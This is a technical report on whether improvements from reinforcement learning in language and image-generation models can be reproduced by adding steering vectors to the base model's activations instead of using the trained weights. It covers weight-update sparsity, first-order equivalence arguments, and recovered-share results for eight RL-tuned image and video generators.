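# Whether Gains from Reinforcement Learning Can Be Moved to a Base Model as Activations or Stay in the Trained Weights

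## What reinforcement learning changes in a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The weights are the billions of stored numbers that determine what text the model produces from its input. AI developers use reinforcement learning heavily to improve performance in mathematics and programming. When the improved model runs, its new weights produce different activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. Copying the activations responsible for the improvement into the model as it was before training might produce the better answers without the new weights, or the new weights might be indispensable.

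In this report, the base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. Some base models have already had other training after pre-training. The RL-tuned model is the same model after reinforcement learning has changed its weights. The weight change, ΔW, is the difference between the two sets of weights, and the RL gain is the difference between the two models' scores on the same test.

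### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Given the prompt "Seven times eight is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, which gives four vectors if each word is one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers, whose design makes the model a transformer.

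Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. At the position of "is", the stream starts with information about only the word "is". By the last layer, it must contain enough information to make "fifty" the most likely next word.

Attention carries the information about seven and eight to the position of "is". At every position, each attention layer computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at "is" with the keys at "Seven", "times", "eight" and "is" itself. The more closely a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the layer adds to the residual stream at "is". Each layer also has an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final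 position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

A different prompt, such as "Nine times six is", would run through the same weights but produce different activations. Weights are stored on disk between uses, while activations exist only during a computation. A researcher can therefore change activations without changing the weights, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream halfway through the model's layers.

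Models write one token at a time. After producing "fifty", the model must process that token before it can produce "six". To avoid recomputing the keys and values of the first four tokens, the software stores them in the KV cache. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through these keys and values. If a researcher alters the activations at "eight", the keys and values in the layers above also change, so a single alteration can affect every token that follows.

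### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a simple program scores the model's answers, by comparing the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem or by running tests for a programming problem. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, an RL gain of 62.3 percentage points.

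The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 in the case of R1-Zero), and the program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, none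 is above average and the question provides no signal.

Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to predict, token by token, example text that developers want it to produce. *DeepSeekMath* expresses supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in one formula. Both methods change the probability of the tokens in some text, but they differ in the source of the text and the multiplier on each token. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from a prepared dataset, and its multiplier is always 1. GRPO uses text from the model in training, and its multiplier depends mainly on the advantage, which can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make a model more likely to produce text it would almost never have written, whereas each GRPO update uses only answers the model has just sampled.

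In work on reasoning models, distillation means supervised fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. It is easy to confuse with reinforcement learning because the stronger model has often been trained that way itself. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models are the main example. As Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning stage. An experiment on an R1-Distill model and its base therefore tests the effects of distillation, and its result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

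Any of these methods can update all of a model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training updates about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. At rank 1, the addition can only change the matrix's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, even at ranks as low as 1.

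### How far the weights move

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models with the versions they started from, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The team used the term "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include six models trained with methods that learn from a fixed set of preferred answers, without sampling new ones. In the other four, 68.5% to 86% of weights were unchanged, with the highest share in R1-Zero. The changed weights were in almost every layer and matrix. When the team repeated two training runs and updated only those weights, the resulting models did as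 well as the models from the original runs or better.

However, the number of weights counted as changed depends heavily on the test. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the smallest change it can record is larger for larger weights. A single fixed threshold for counting a weight as changed is therefore a poor test. Using a test suited to the format, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest reinforcement learning figures came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long training run. When the team raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, most of the apparent sparsity in the changes disappeared.

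Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why so few weights appear to change. Each training step applies updates to about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the weights look identical afterwards in bfloat16, because a change shows up in that format only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's own size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step at reinforcement learning's low learning rates is about 0.000003. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small steps add up, and the change would show after about 26 steps in the same direction. The "small subnetwork" is therefore partly a product of rounding, but probably not entirely. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and in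 the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict.

Measuring the size of the weight changes avoids having to decide which weights count as changed, and the measured changes are small. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the sum of the absolute changes in all weights by the sum of the absolute weights of the two models combined. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the ratio was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 after supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of data and number of steps. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratios were 0.0014 and 0.0094. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar order of magnitude for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose main weight matrices changed by about 0.1% of their size. A LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model changed the corresponding matrices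 about one-seventh as much, though the difference in model size makes that comparison less reliable.

Low learning rates may help explain the gap between the two kinds of training, as may the source of the text. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of weights unchanged, which suggests that imitating unfamiliar text causes the large changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make a related argument about behavior. They find that reinforcement learning that samples from the current model tends towards the solutions to a new task that keep its output probabilities closest to the original model's.

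Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions it uses, and found it to be above 99% of the maximum. But Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows that such counts reveal little, since pure noise scores 99.6% on a similar measure. When Altaf used supervised fine-tuning on small models, the updates had a few strong directions and many weak ones. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning. It also reports that most of the reasoning gain comes from the single strongest direction of each matrix's update, although that direction accounts for little of the update's total size. If this holds up, the part of ΔW that matters could be much simpler than ΔW as a whole.

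A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect. When Altaf replaced one model's post-training update with random noise of the same size, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60% to 5%.

### How far the activations move

In one preliminary comparison, small changes in weights did not add up to large changes in activations, although over dozens of layers they could have. Tsatsos describes the comparison in an appendix. It used the SimpleRL models, a public set trained from their base models by reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos gave each model and its base the same short prompts and compared their residual streams. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was at least 0.9998, an angle of about one degree or less. For the R1-Distill models, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96, or angles of roughly 16 to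 38 degrees.

Tsatsos writes that the SimpleRL checkpoints provide no evidence about reinforcement learning in general, and left them out of the main study. This caution seems right, because the prompts were short requests written to test safety behavior, and the measurement covered only the last eight tokens of each, whereas the training had rewarded long solutions to mathematics problems. Other reinforcement learning runs have also moved activations much further. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a rank-64 LoRA to train Qwen3-8B, which can answer either directly or after a long stretch of written reasoning, in its direct mode. On identical text, the model's average activations moved 56% of the way towards those of the reasoning mode, measured along the line between the two modes.

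A model's answers can change a lot even when most of its activations barely change, because each token depends on the ones before it. Meng and colleagues compared next-token probabilities at every position in answers to AIME problems. The SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions. For a version trained with DAPO, a less constrained variant of GRPO, this was true at more than 83% of positions. The differences at the remaining positions can be enough to change the rest of a solution.

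The weight change, ΔW, causes the RL gain, since nothing else about the model is different. But ΔW can only affect an answer by changing the model's activations. On the prompt "Seven times eight is", the RL-tuned model's residual stream at a given layer differs from the base model's, and a researcher with both models can record that difference and add it to the base model's residual stream. On another prompt, the difference may be nearly the same, or it may be something that only the trained weights can compute. The question is whether what the trained weights add at run time can be extracted and used without them.

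## What it would mean for a gain to be portable

The weight change from RL affects answers only through activations, so copying every activation of the RL-tuned model into the base model would always reproduce the gain. This would be pointless, because the RL-tuned model would have to run first to produce those activations. Whether a gain is portable therefore depends on how much of it an intervention on the base model reproduces, and on what the base model still needs from the RL-tuned model at run time.

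### The recovered share

The recovered share is the part of the RL gain that an intervention reproduces:

recovered share = (steered base − base) / (RL-tuned − base)

Each term is a score on the same test, and "steered base" means the base model with the intervention in place. A share of 0% means the intervention did not change the score, and 100% means the steered base scored the same as the RL-tuned model.

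*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this figure for π0.5, a model that controls robots. On one set of simulated tasks, the base model succeeded 95.4% of the time and the RL-tuned model 99.2%. When the researchers added vectors representing the activation shift from reinforcement learning, the base model reached 98.8%, so the recovered share was 3.4/3.8, or 89.5%.

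That number is less precise than it looks because the RL gain was only 3.8 percentage points, so an error of one point in the steered score would move the share by 26 points. The share also depends on the strength, the number by which researchers multiply a vector before adding it. On another set of tasks, a strength of 0.5 recovered 50% of the gain, while a strength of 2 cut the success rate from 82.8% to 73.2%, a recovered share of about −89%. The study reports the best of four strengths, which biases the shares upwards unless researchers choose the strength on separate tasks.

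The recovered share of a gain can also exceed 100%. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images and videos by removing noise step by step. On one video model, steering vectors recovered 111.9% of the RL gain, with a 95% interval of 106.5% to 118.0%. The team fitted the vectors to imitate the RL-tuned model's outputs, without using the score, so imitation errors could raise the score as well as lower it.

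The two models can also behave differently even when the recovered share is high. For an image model trained to render text, the vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain but closed only 68.9% of the gap between the base and RL-tuned models' predictions during noise removal. The recovered share measures performance on one test, and another test of the same two models could give a different share.

### What the trained model must still supply

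Interventions can be ranked by what they require from the trained model at run time, once any preparation is over.

| Intervention | What happens in the base model | What the trained model supplies at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | The same vector is added for every input | Nothing |
| Gated vector | A vector is added only at chosen moments | The timing |
| Per-input patching | The trained model's activations replace the base model's on each input | The content, for every input |
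| Weight change | The trained weights replace the original ones | Everything |

Of these, only a steering vector is portable in the strong sense, meaning that it still works after researchers have discarded the trained model. They may need the trained model to find the vector, which is a short list of numbers (4,096 per layer for Llama-3.1-8B), but they need only the base model to use it. Steering is also easy to undo, which *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts as an advantage over fine-tuning.

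Using a gated vector requires deciding when to add it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a base model writes the text, and a classifier derived from a model trained to reason at length determines when to add each of several vectors. If that decision depends on the trained model's activations, the trained model has to keep running. Researchers could instead train a classifier that reads only the base model's activations, and then discard the trained model. But this classifier would be a new component with its own learned weights, and the more complicated it was, the less sense it would make to say that the gain had moved as activations.

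Per-input patching requires running the trained model on every input. Running both models takes more compute than running the trained model alone, so the method has no obvious practical use. It is useful as a diagnostic because it can show which activations carry a gain, even when those activations differ between inputs.

### When copying activations proves nothing

Per-input patching can succeed for a trivial reason. After the last layer, a transformer normalizes the residual stream h and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

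token scores = U · norm(h)

If two models share the unembedding matrix U and the final normalization, copying the trained model's final hidden state h into the base model produces exactly the trained model's token scores. Repeating this for every token would make the base model write the trained model's answers. This would recover 100% of the gain, even if the base model's own layers contributed nothing.

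*Look Before You Leap* (2023) shows that the effect of copying an activation from one run to another depends on the layer. The experiment used one model, Pythia-2.8B, and pairs of prompts that each contained a text and a question about it. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the model's run on the second. Before layer 13, the copy had no effect on the answer. After layer 27, the model usually gave the first prompt's answer. In between, it answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's text. Only the copies at these middle layers moved something that the second run then used in its own computation.

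A large effect at a particular layer also does not show that the computation happens there, because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have added. In an example from *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the researchers replaced the final state of a request for the weather in Tokyo with the state from a greeting. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect of such replacements kept growing, from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, with no peak in between to show where the model chose a tool.

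The trivial result holds only if the two models turn the final state into tokens in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after supervised fine-tuning. Copying the base model's states into the fine-tuned model restored the original behavior fully at layers 14 to 20, but only partly at layers 24 to 32. Fine-tuning had also changed the final normalization and the output layer, so the fine-tuned model turned the copied states into tokens differently.

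A patching experiment is informative only if the base model still has to compute part of the answer. Researchers can patch a middle layer, a few token positions or a small part of the residual stream, and then check whether the base model's own layers compute the rest.

### How a weight change differs from a steering vector

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that multiply an input vector. If z is the input to a matrix W, the base model computes Wz. After reinforcement learning, the same layer computes

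(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz

The added shift, ΔWz, depends on z, so it can differ for every prompt and token. A steering vector s added in the same place gives Wz + s, where s is the same for every input.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both in one formula. Many layers also add a constant vector c, called the bias, and the general form of an intervention is

(W + k₁ΔW)z + (c + k₂Δc)

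where k₁ and k₂ set the strengths. Training a matrix corresponds to changing W, and adding a steering vector corresponds to changing only c. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Δc has only 4,096 numbers, less than 1% as many as a rank-64 LoRA. In experiments without reinforcement learning, the team varied the strengths of weight changes, LoRAs and steering vectors, and found similar curves for all three. The intended effect first grew almost in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while strong interventions of every kind made the text less coherent or less relevant.

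The two are closest when ΔW has rank one. Such a change has the form ΔW = b·aᵀ, where a and b are fixed vectors, so the shift is

ΔWz = (aᵀz)b

The fixed direction is b, and the strength, aᵀz, measures how well the input matches a. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering. A LoRA of rank 64 adds 64 such terms, each with its own direction and input-dependent strength.

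Even a LoRA with many available directions may use only one of them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines LoRAs trained by supervised fine-tuning on a single layer. The researchers collected the vectors that each LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from its training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay along a single line. But the absolute value omits the sign, and two vectors on one line can point in opposite directions, in which case a constant vector could not reproduce both.

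For a matrix of any rank, the shift splits exactly into a constant part and a part that varies. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, write μ for the average input and obtain

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is the average shift, which is the same for every input. The second varies with the input and averages to zero. The average squared length of the shift is therefore the squared length of the first term plus the average squared length of the second, so researchers can calculate what fraction of it comes from the constant term.

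The team applied this split to LoRAs trained by supervised fine-tuning on 18 language models. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part accounted for 89% of the shift's average squared length. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy, while removing it preserved 61%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so either part could produce much of the same gain. The effect of the constant part therefore has to be tested directly and can't be inferred from its share of the shift.

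Another reason for caution is that random weight changes also produce similar shifts across inputs. In the trained models, the shift for each input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the mean shift, compared with 0.84 for random LoRA weights. The inputs to a layer probably have so much in common that almost any weight change would push them in a similar direction, whether or not the change was useful.

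A constant vector can still have effects that vary with the input, because later layers process it together with the rest of the residual stream. If G is the function those layers compute, adding a small vector s to a state h changes their output by approximately J(h)s, where J(h) is the matrix of G's derivatives at h. This change varies with the input because J(h) does. Close to the output, few layers remain to create such differences. Consistent with this, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that fixed vectors trained with reinforcement learning work well in early and middle layers but less well near the output, where LoRA and full weight updates remain effective.

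### The first-order equivalence

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a change in activations can replace a change in weights. They analyzed the gated MLP, the version used in most modern language models. For an input h, it computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The matrices W_g and W_u turn h into two longer lists of numbers. The function φ acts on each number in the first list, ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and W_d maps the result m back to the original length.

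Suppose researchers leave the weights alone and add a small shift Δh to the input. To first order, which means ignoring products of small changes, the output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If training instead makes small changes to the three matrices, the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

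The expressions in brackets have the same form, with W_g Δh in place of ΔW_g h and W_u Δh in place of ΔW_u h. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart because it comes from the change to the output matrix, and a shift added before the MLP still passes through the old one. A shift added after the MLP can include this term because it changes the output directly.

Adila and colleagues recommend adding the shift later still, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the full residual stream at that point, so a shift confined to the MLP would miss changes that arrive through attention or from earlier layers. To study the best possible shift at this location, the team defined an "oracle":

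δh_oracle = h_FT − h_base

Here h_FT and h_base are the fine-tuned and base models' states on the same input. Adding the oracle to h_base gives exactly h_FT, so this is equivalent to per-input patching. The team treats the oracle as a theoretical target because computing it requires the fine-tuned model.

A weight change is therefore equivalent to an activation change that depends on the input. To match the terms in brackets, W_g Δh must equal ΔW_g h, so Δh has to change whenever h does. The paper calls its main method steering, but the method meets this requirement by adding the output of a small trained network that takes h as input. After supervised fine-tuning on six tasks, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, depending on the model. A version with one constant vector per layer fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points. The paper's reinforcement learning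 experiment used only the input-dependent method, so it does not test whether a constant vector is enough.

The equivalence fails when changes are large, because the products that the first-order formulas ignore begin to matter. The structure of a layer also limits it. A simplified transformer layer outputs x + F(x), the unchanged input plus what the layer computes. Fine-tuning can alter F(x) alone, but an intervention after the layer acts on the sum. Let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose that fine-tuning triples F. For x = 1 the output goes from 2 to 4, and for x = −1 it stays at −1. Adding the same constant to both outputs cannot produce this result, nor can multiplying both by the same number. The oracle can, by adding 2 to the first output and 0 to the second.

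Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, used a similar approximation to convert a weight change into a steering vector. They multiplied the weight change by a strength t, so that t = 0 gives the base model and t = 1 the trained one. For small t, the activations at a given layer are approximately

h(x) + t·g(x)

where x is the input to that layer and g(x) is the rate at which the activations change as t rises from zero. Because g(x) depends on the input, the team averaged it over many inputs, which gives the constant vector with the smallest mean squared error.

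The method has two sources of error. The activations may not change linearly as t grows, and the average may fit particular inputs poorly. Kunda and colleagues derived upper bounds on both errors, and these bounds shrink when the activations' second derivatives are small, meaning that the rate of change stays nearly constant.

They tested the method on LoRAs trained by supervised fine-tuning to write in particular styles. Averaged over three models, the vectors produced bullet points in 63.5% of the cases that called for them, compared with 94.3% for the LoRAs. For answers built around elaborate analogies, the figures were 20.2% and 74.2%. The comparison favors the LoRAs because they acted on every layer, while the vectors acted on only one. The larger loss for analogies makes sense if a good analogy depends more on the question than a bullet point does.

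### Why an average can fail

A small example shows what an average can miss. Suppose a layer receives only two inputs, z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), equally often, and reinforcement learning has added the rank-one change ΔW = b·aᵀ to its weights.

If a = (1, 0.9), then aᵀz is 1 for the first input and 0.9 for the second, so the shifts are b and 0.9b. Their average, 0.95b, is close to both. This constant part accounts for 99.7% of the shifts' average squared length, so a mean-difference vector would work well for both inputs.

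If a = (1, −1), the shifts are b and −b, and their average is zero. Suppose b makes the model correctly answer "yes" to the first input and −b makes it correctly answer "no" to the second, so the RL-tuned model gets both right. Adding the average changes nothing, so it recovers 0% of the gain. Per-input patching recovers 100% because it adds the correct shift for each input. A gated vector would do equally well if a rule could tell the inputs apart and set the sign.

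A steering vector at an earlier layer can work even when the average shift is zero. Suppose the earlier activations contain a third number, u, and a later layer computes u(z₁ − z₂)b, where z₁ and z₂ are the two numbers in z. Gated MLPs can perform such multiplications. In the base model u is always 0, so the result is always zero. Adding the constant vector (0, 0, 1) to the earlier activations sets u to 1 for both inputs, and the later layer then produces b for the first and −b for the second. These outputs average to zero, so a researcher who averaged the shifts after the multiplication would find nothing. Yet one fixed vector recovers the whole gain, because the base model already contains the computation that chooses the sign.

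Meral and colleagues measured how much is lost by averaging in two image models trained with reinforcement learning, one to produce images that people prefer and one to render text. They recorded the shift that each model's LoRA caused at every block, then added either the average shift or the full shift for each input to the base model. The full shift necessarily closed the entire gap between the base and RL-tuned models' predictions. The average closed 62.5% of the gap for the preference-trained model but only 30.8% for the text-rendering model, whose task requires different letters for every prompt. However, fitted vectors, which are also the same for every input, recovered far more of the text-rendering gain than averaged ones did. The failure of a mean-difference vector therefore does not show that a gain exists only in the weights, because a better-chosen vector may still transfer it.

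## Extracting a fixed vector from the trained model

Researchers can test whether a fixed vector is enough by deriving one from an RL-tuned model and adding it to the base model. The test has five steps:

1. Run the base model and the RL-tuned model on the same inputs.
2. Reduce the difference between them to constants, either by averaging the differences in activations or by fitting vectors that make the base model's outputs match the RL-tuned model's.
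3. Add the constants to the base model without changing its weights.
4. Score the steered base model on new inputs and calculate the recovered share.
5. Repeat the procedure with controls of the same size, such as random vectors of equal length or an equally small weight change.

The controls matter because fitted vectors are new parameters, and training almost any new parameters on a better model's outputs might improve a model.

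The most extensive test of this kind, a November 2026 study by Meral and colleagues, covers six image generators and two video generators. Other researchers had trained all eight with reinforcement learning and released them publicly.

### Adding a constant to an image generator

A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image in a series of steps. At each step, it uses the current noisy image and the prompt to predict a velocity, which specifies how to change the image to make it less noisy. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the model the team studied most closely, takes 40 steps. Like a language model, it consists of blocks with attention and MLP layers that update a vector for each token. But it has two streams of tokens, one for the text of the prompt and one for patches of the image. In each block, every token attends to keys and values from both streams.

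SD3.5-M makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference between them, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely:

velocity = v_empty + 4.5 (v_prompt − v_empty)

After each block, the team added one vector to every token in a stream. The vectors were the same for every prompt, token and random seed, but differed between the two predictions, v_prompt and v_empty, and between the first and second halves of the steps. The team separated the predictions because the formula multiplies a change in v_prompt by 4.5 and a change in v_empty by −3.5, so the effects of a shared vector would partly cancel. SD3.5-M has 47 block outputs of 1,536 numbers each, which makes 47 × 2 × 2 = 188 vectors, or about 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA from reinforcement learning. A simpler version,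 with one vector per block output for both predictions and all steps, still recovered about 81% of the RL gain of a model trained on human preferences.

The team computed mean-difference vectors by running both models on the same noisy images and averaging the difference in each block's output. They worked through the blocks in order, with the earlier vectors in place, to avoid counting any change twice.

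To obtain fitted vectors, they used a method called velocity matching. The RL-tuned model first generated images for a set of training prompts. The team added noise back to these images, ran both models on them and adjusted the vectors to minimize

loss = average of ‖v_steered − v_RL‖²

where v_steered is the steered base model's prediction and v_RL is the RL-tuned model's. Both models' weights stayed frozen, and fitting took at most 17 GPU-hours per image model, including the time to generate the images.

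The loss contains no reward, but the team used the reward on separate validation prompts to choose among three lengths of training for the SD3.5-M models. Choosing by the loss would have given the same length for two of the four models. For the other two, it would have lowered the validation gain by 0.011 and 0.021, which is small compared with their RL gains of 0.344 and 0.271.

### Recovery on eight models

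The table gives the recovered share for each model. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are models that predict which images people will prefer.

| Base model | What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | The same, with no penalty for drifting from the base model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Correctly written text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
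| SD3.5-M | Requested objects and colors (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) and other ratings | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Solving visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

Fitted vectors recovered at least 89.8% of every gain from reinforcement learning. Training had updated all the weights in two of the models, Wan2.2 and the FLUX.1-dev model trained on HPSv2.1, so the result does not depend on the low rank of a LoRA.

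The evidence on video is weaker. The team examined six RL-tuned video models, and only these two had clearly improved on the reward the team measured. The Wan2.2 base model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on puzzles, and reinforcement learning improved it only a little more, so the 95% interval for its recovered share is wide, from 76.2% to 105.6%.

The vectors also reproduced effects that the reward didn't measure. Reinforcement learning on PickScore had reduced the color variation in SD3.5-M's images to 55.0% of the base model's, and the vectors reduced it to 54.2%. The variety among images for the same prompt fell to 51.7% with reinforcement learning and 52.2% with the vectors. Moving a gain in this way is therefore likely to move its drawbacks too. On two other preference scores, the vectors gained about as much as the RL-tuned model. Twenty-five human raters preferred the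 steered images to the base model's 64% of the time but had no clear preference between the steered images and the RL-tuned model's.

### Why fitting succeeds where averaging fails

Averaging recovered 12.2% and 21.5% of the gains on the two image models whose rewards checked for specific content, compared with 59% to 79% of the other gains. The puzzle-solving model is a partial exception to this pattern because its outputs also have to be specific, but its margin of error is too wide to conclude much from that.

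Meral and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. In the SD3.5-M model trained on PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised the recovered share from 61% to 79%. In the text-rendering model, the averaged vectors largely missed the direction that mattered. When the team split each fitted vector into a part along the averaged vector and a part at right angles to it, the right-angle part alone kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain, while the part along the average kept only 24%.

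This can happen because averaging and fitting have different objectives. The average is the constant closest to the changes in a block's output, and it treats all directions in that output alike. The effect on the final image depends on later blocks, which may respond strongly to a small component of the change and hardly at all to a large one. Fitting takes this into account because it compares the models' final predictions. In the text-rendering model, the largest components of the vectors were unimportant. Within the text stream, 64% of the vectors' squared length lay along the eight directions in which the base model's activations vary most. When the team removed those components from all the vectors, the gain increased slightly.

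Also, more than one vector works. The team fitted two sets of vectors for text rendering, one starting from zero and the other from the averaged vectors. The two sets produced nearly the same gain, although their cosine similarity was only 0.33. The second set stayed close to its starting point, with a similarity of 0.97 to the averaged vectors, but the part added by fitting had a similarity of 0.90 to the first set. The averaged vectors seem to have contributed little except length.

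These results suggest that the experiment by Kunda and colleagues does not show how much of the training a fixed vector could reproduce. Their steering vectors produced writing styles less reliably than the supervised LoRAs they came from. But the team obtained the vectors by averaging and did not fit them to the LoRAs' outputs, and fitted vectors might have done much better.

### Prompts that the base model rarely solves

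Fixed vectors might recover most of the gain on average but still fail on the hardest prompts. Meral and colleagues checked this with GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. For each of four random seeds, they selected the prompts that the base model had failed with the other three, which gave 146 prompts. With the remaining seed, the base model succeeded on 14.9% of them. Reinforcement learning raised this success rate by 64 percentage points, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain.

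In 641 individual cases, each consisting of one prompt and one seed, the base model failed and the RL-tuned model succeeded. The fitted vectors solved 91.4% of these and the averaged vectors 30.1%. The RL-tuned model solved only 93.3% of the same prompts when it started from different noise, so the vectors could not be expected to solve every case. On text rendering, the fitted vectors solved 75.3% of 1,382 such cases, slightly more than the 71.6% that the RL-tuned model solved with different noise.

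Adding "with clear, legible text" to the prompt raised the text score by only 0.011, compared with 0.324 for the vectors. The team also tried adding one fitted vector to the signal that adjusts the normalization layers throughout the model, but this gained only 0.032. In earlier work they cite, a single fitted prompt token recovered 7% to 32% of the gains of similar models. A fixed vector can therefore fail because researchers add it in the wrong place.

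### How one constant affects each prompt differently

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, yet they make the model write "Spin Masters" on one image and "Deep Learning" on another, so the difference in text must come from the base model's weights.

To find where this happens, the team used a form of patching on SD3.5-M. They ran the steered model as usual, but whenever image tokens read from text tokens, they substituted the keys and values that the unsteered base model computed on the same noisy image. The vectors then kept only 20.5% of their gain on text rendering and 10.5% on PickScore. With the same substitution, the RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5%. When the team instead made the substitution where text tokens read from image tokens, at least 84.4% of every gain remained. The vectors and the trained weights therefore both act mainly by changing what the image tokens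 read from the text.

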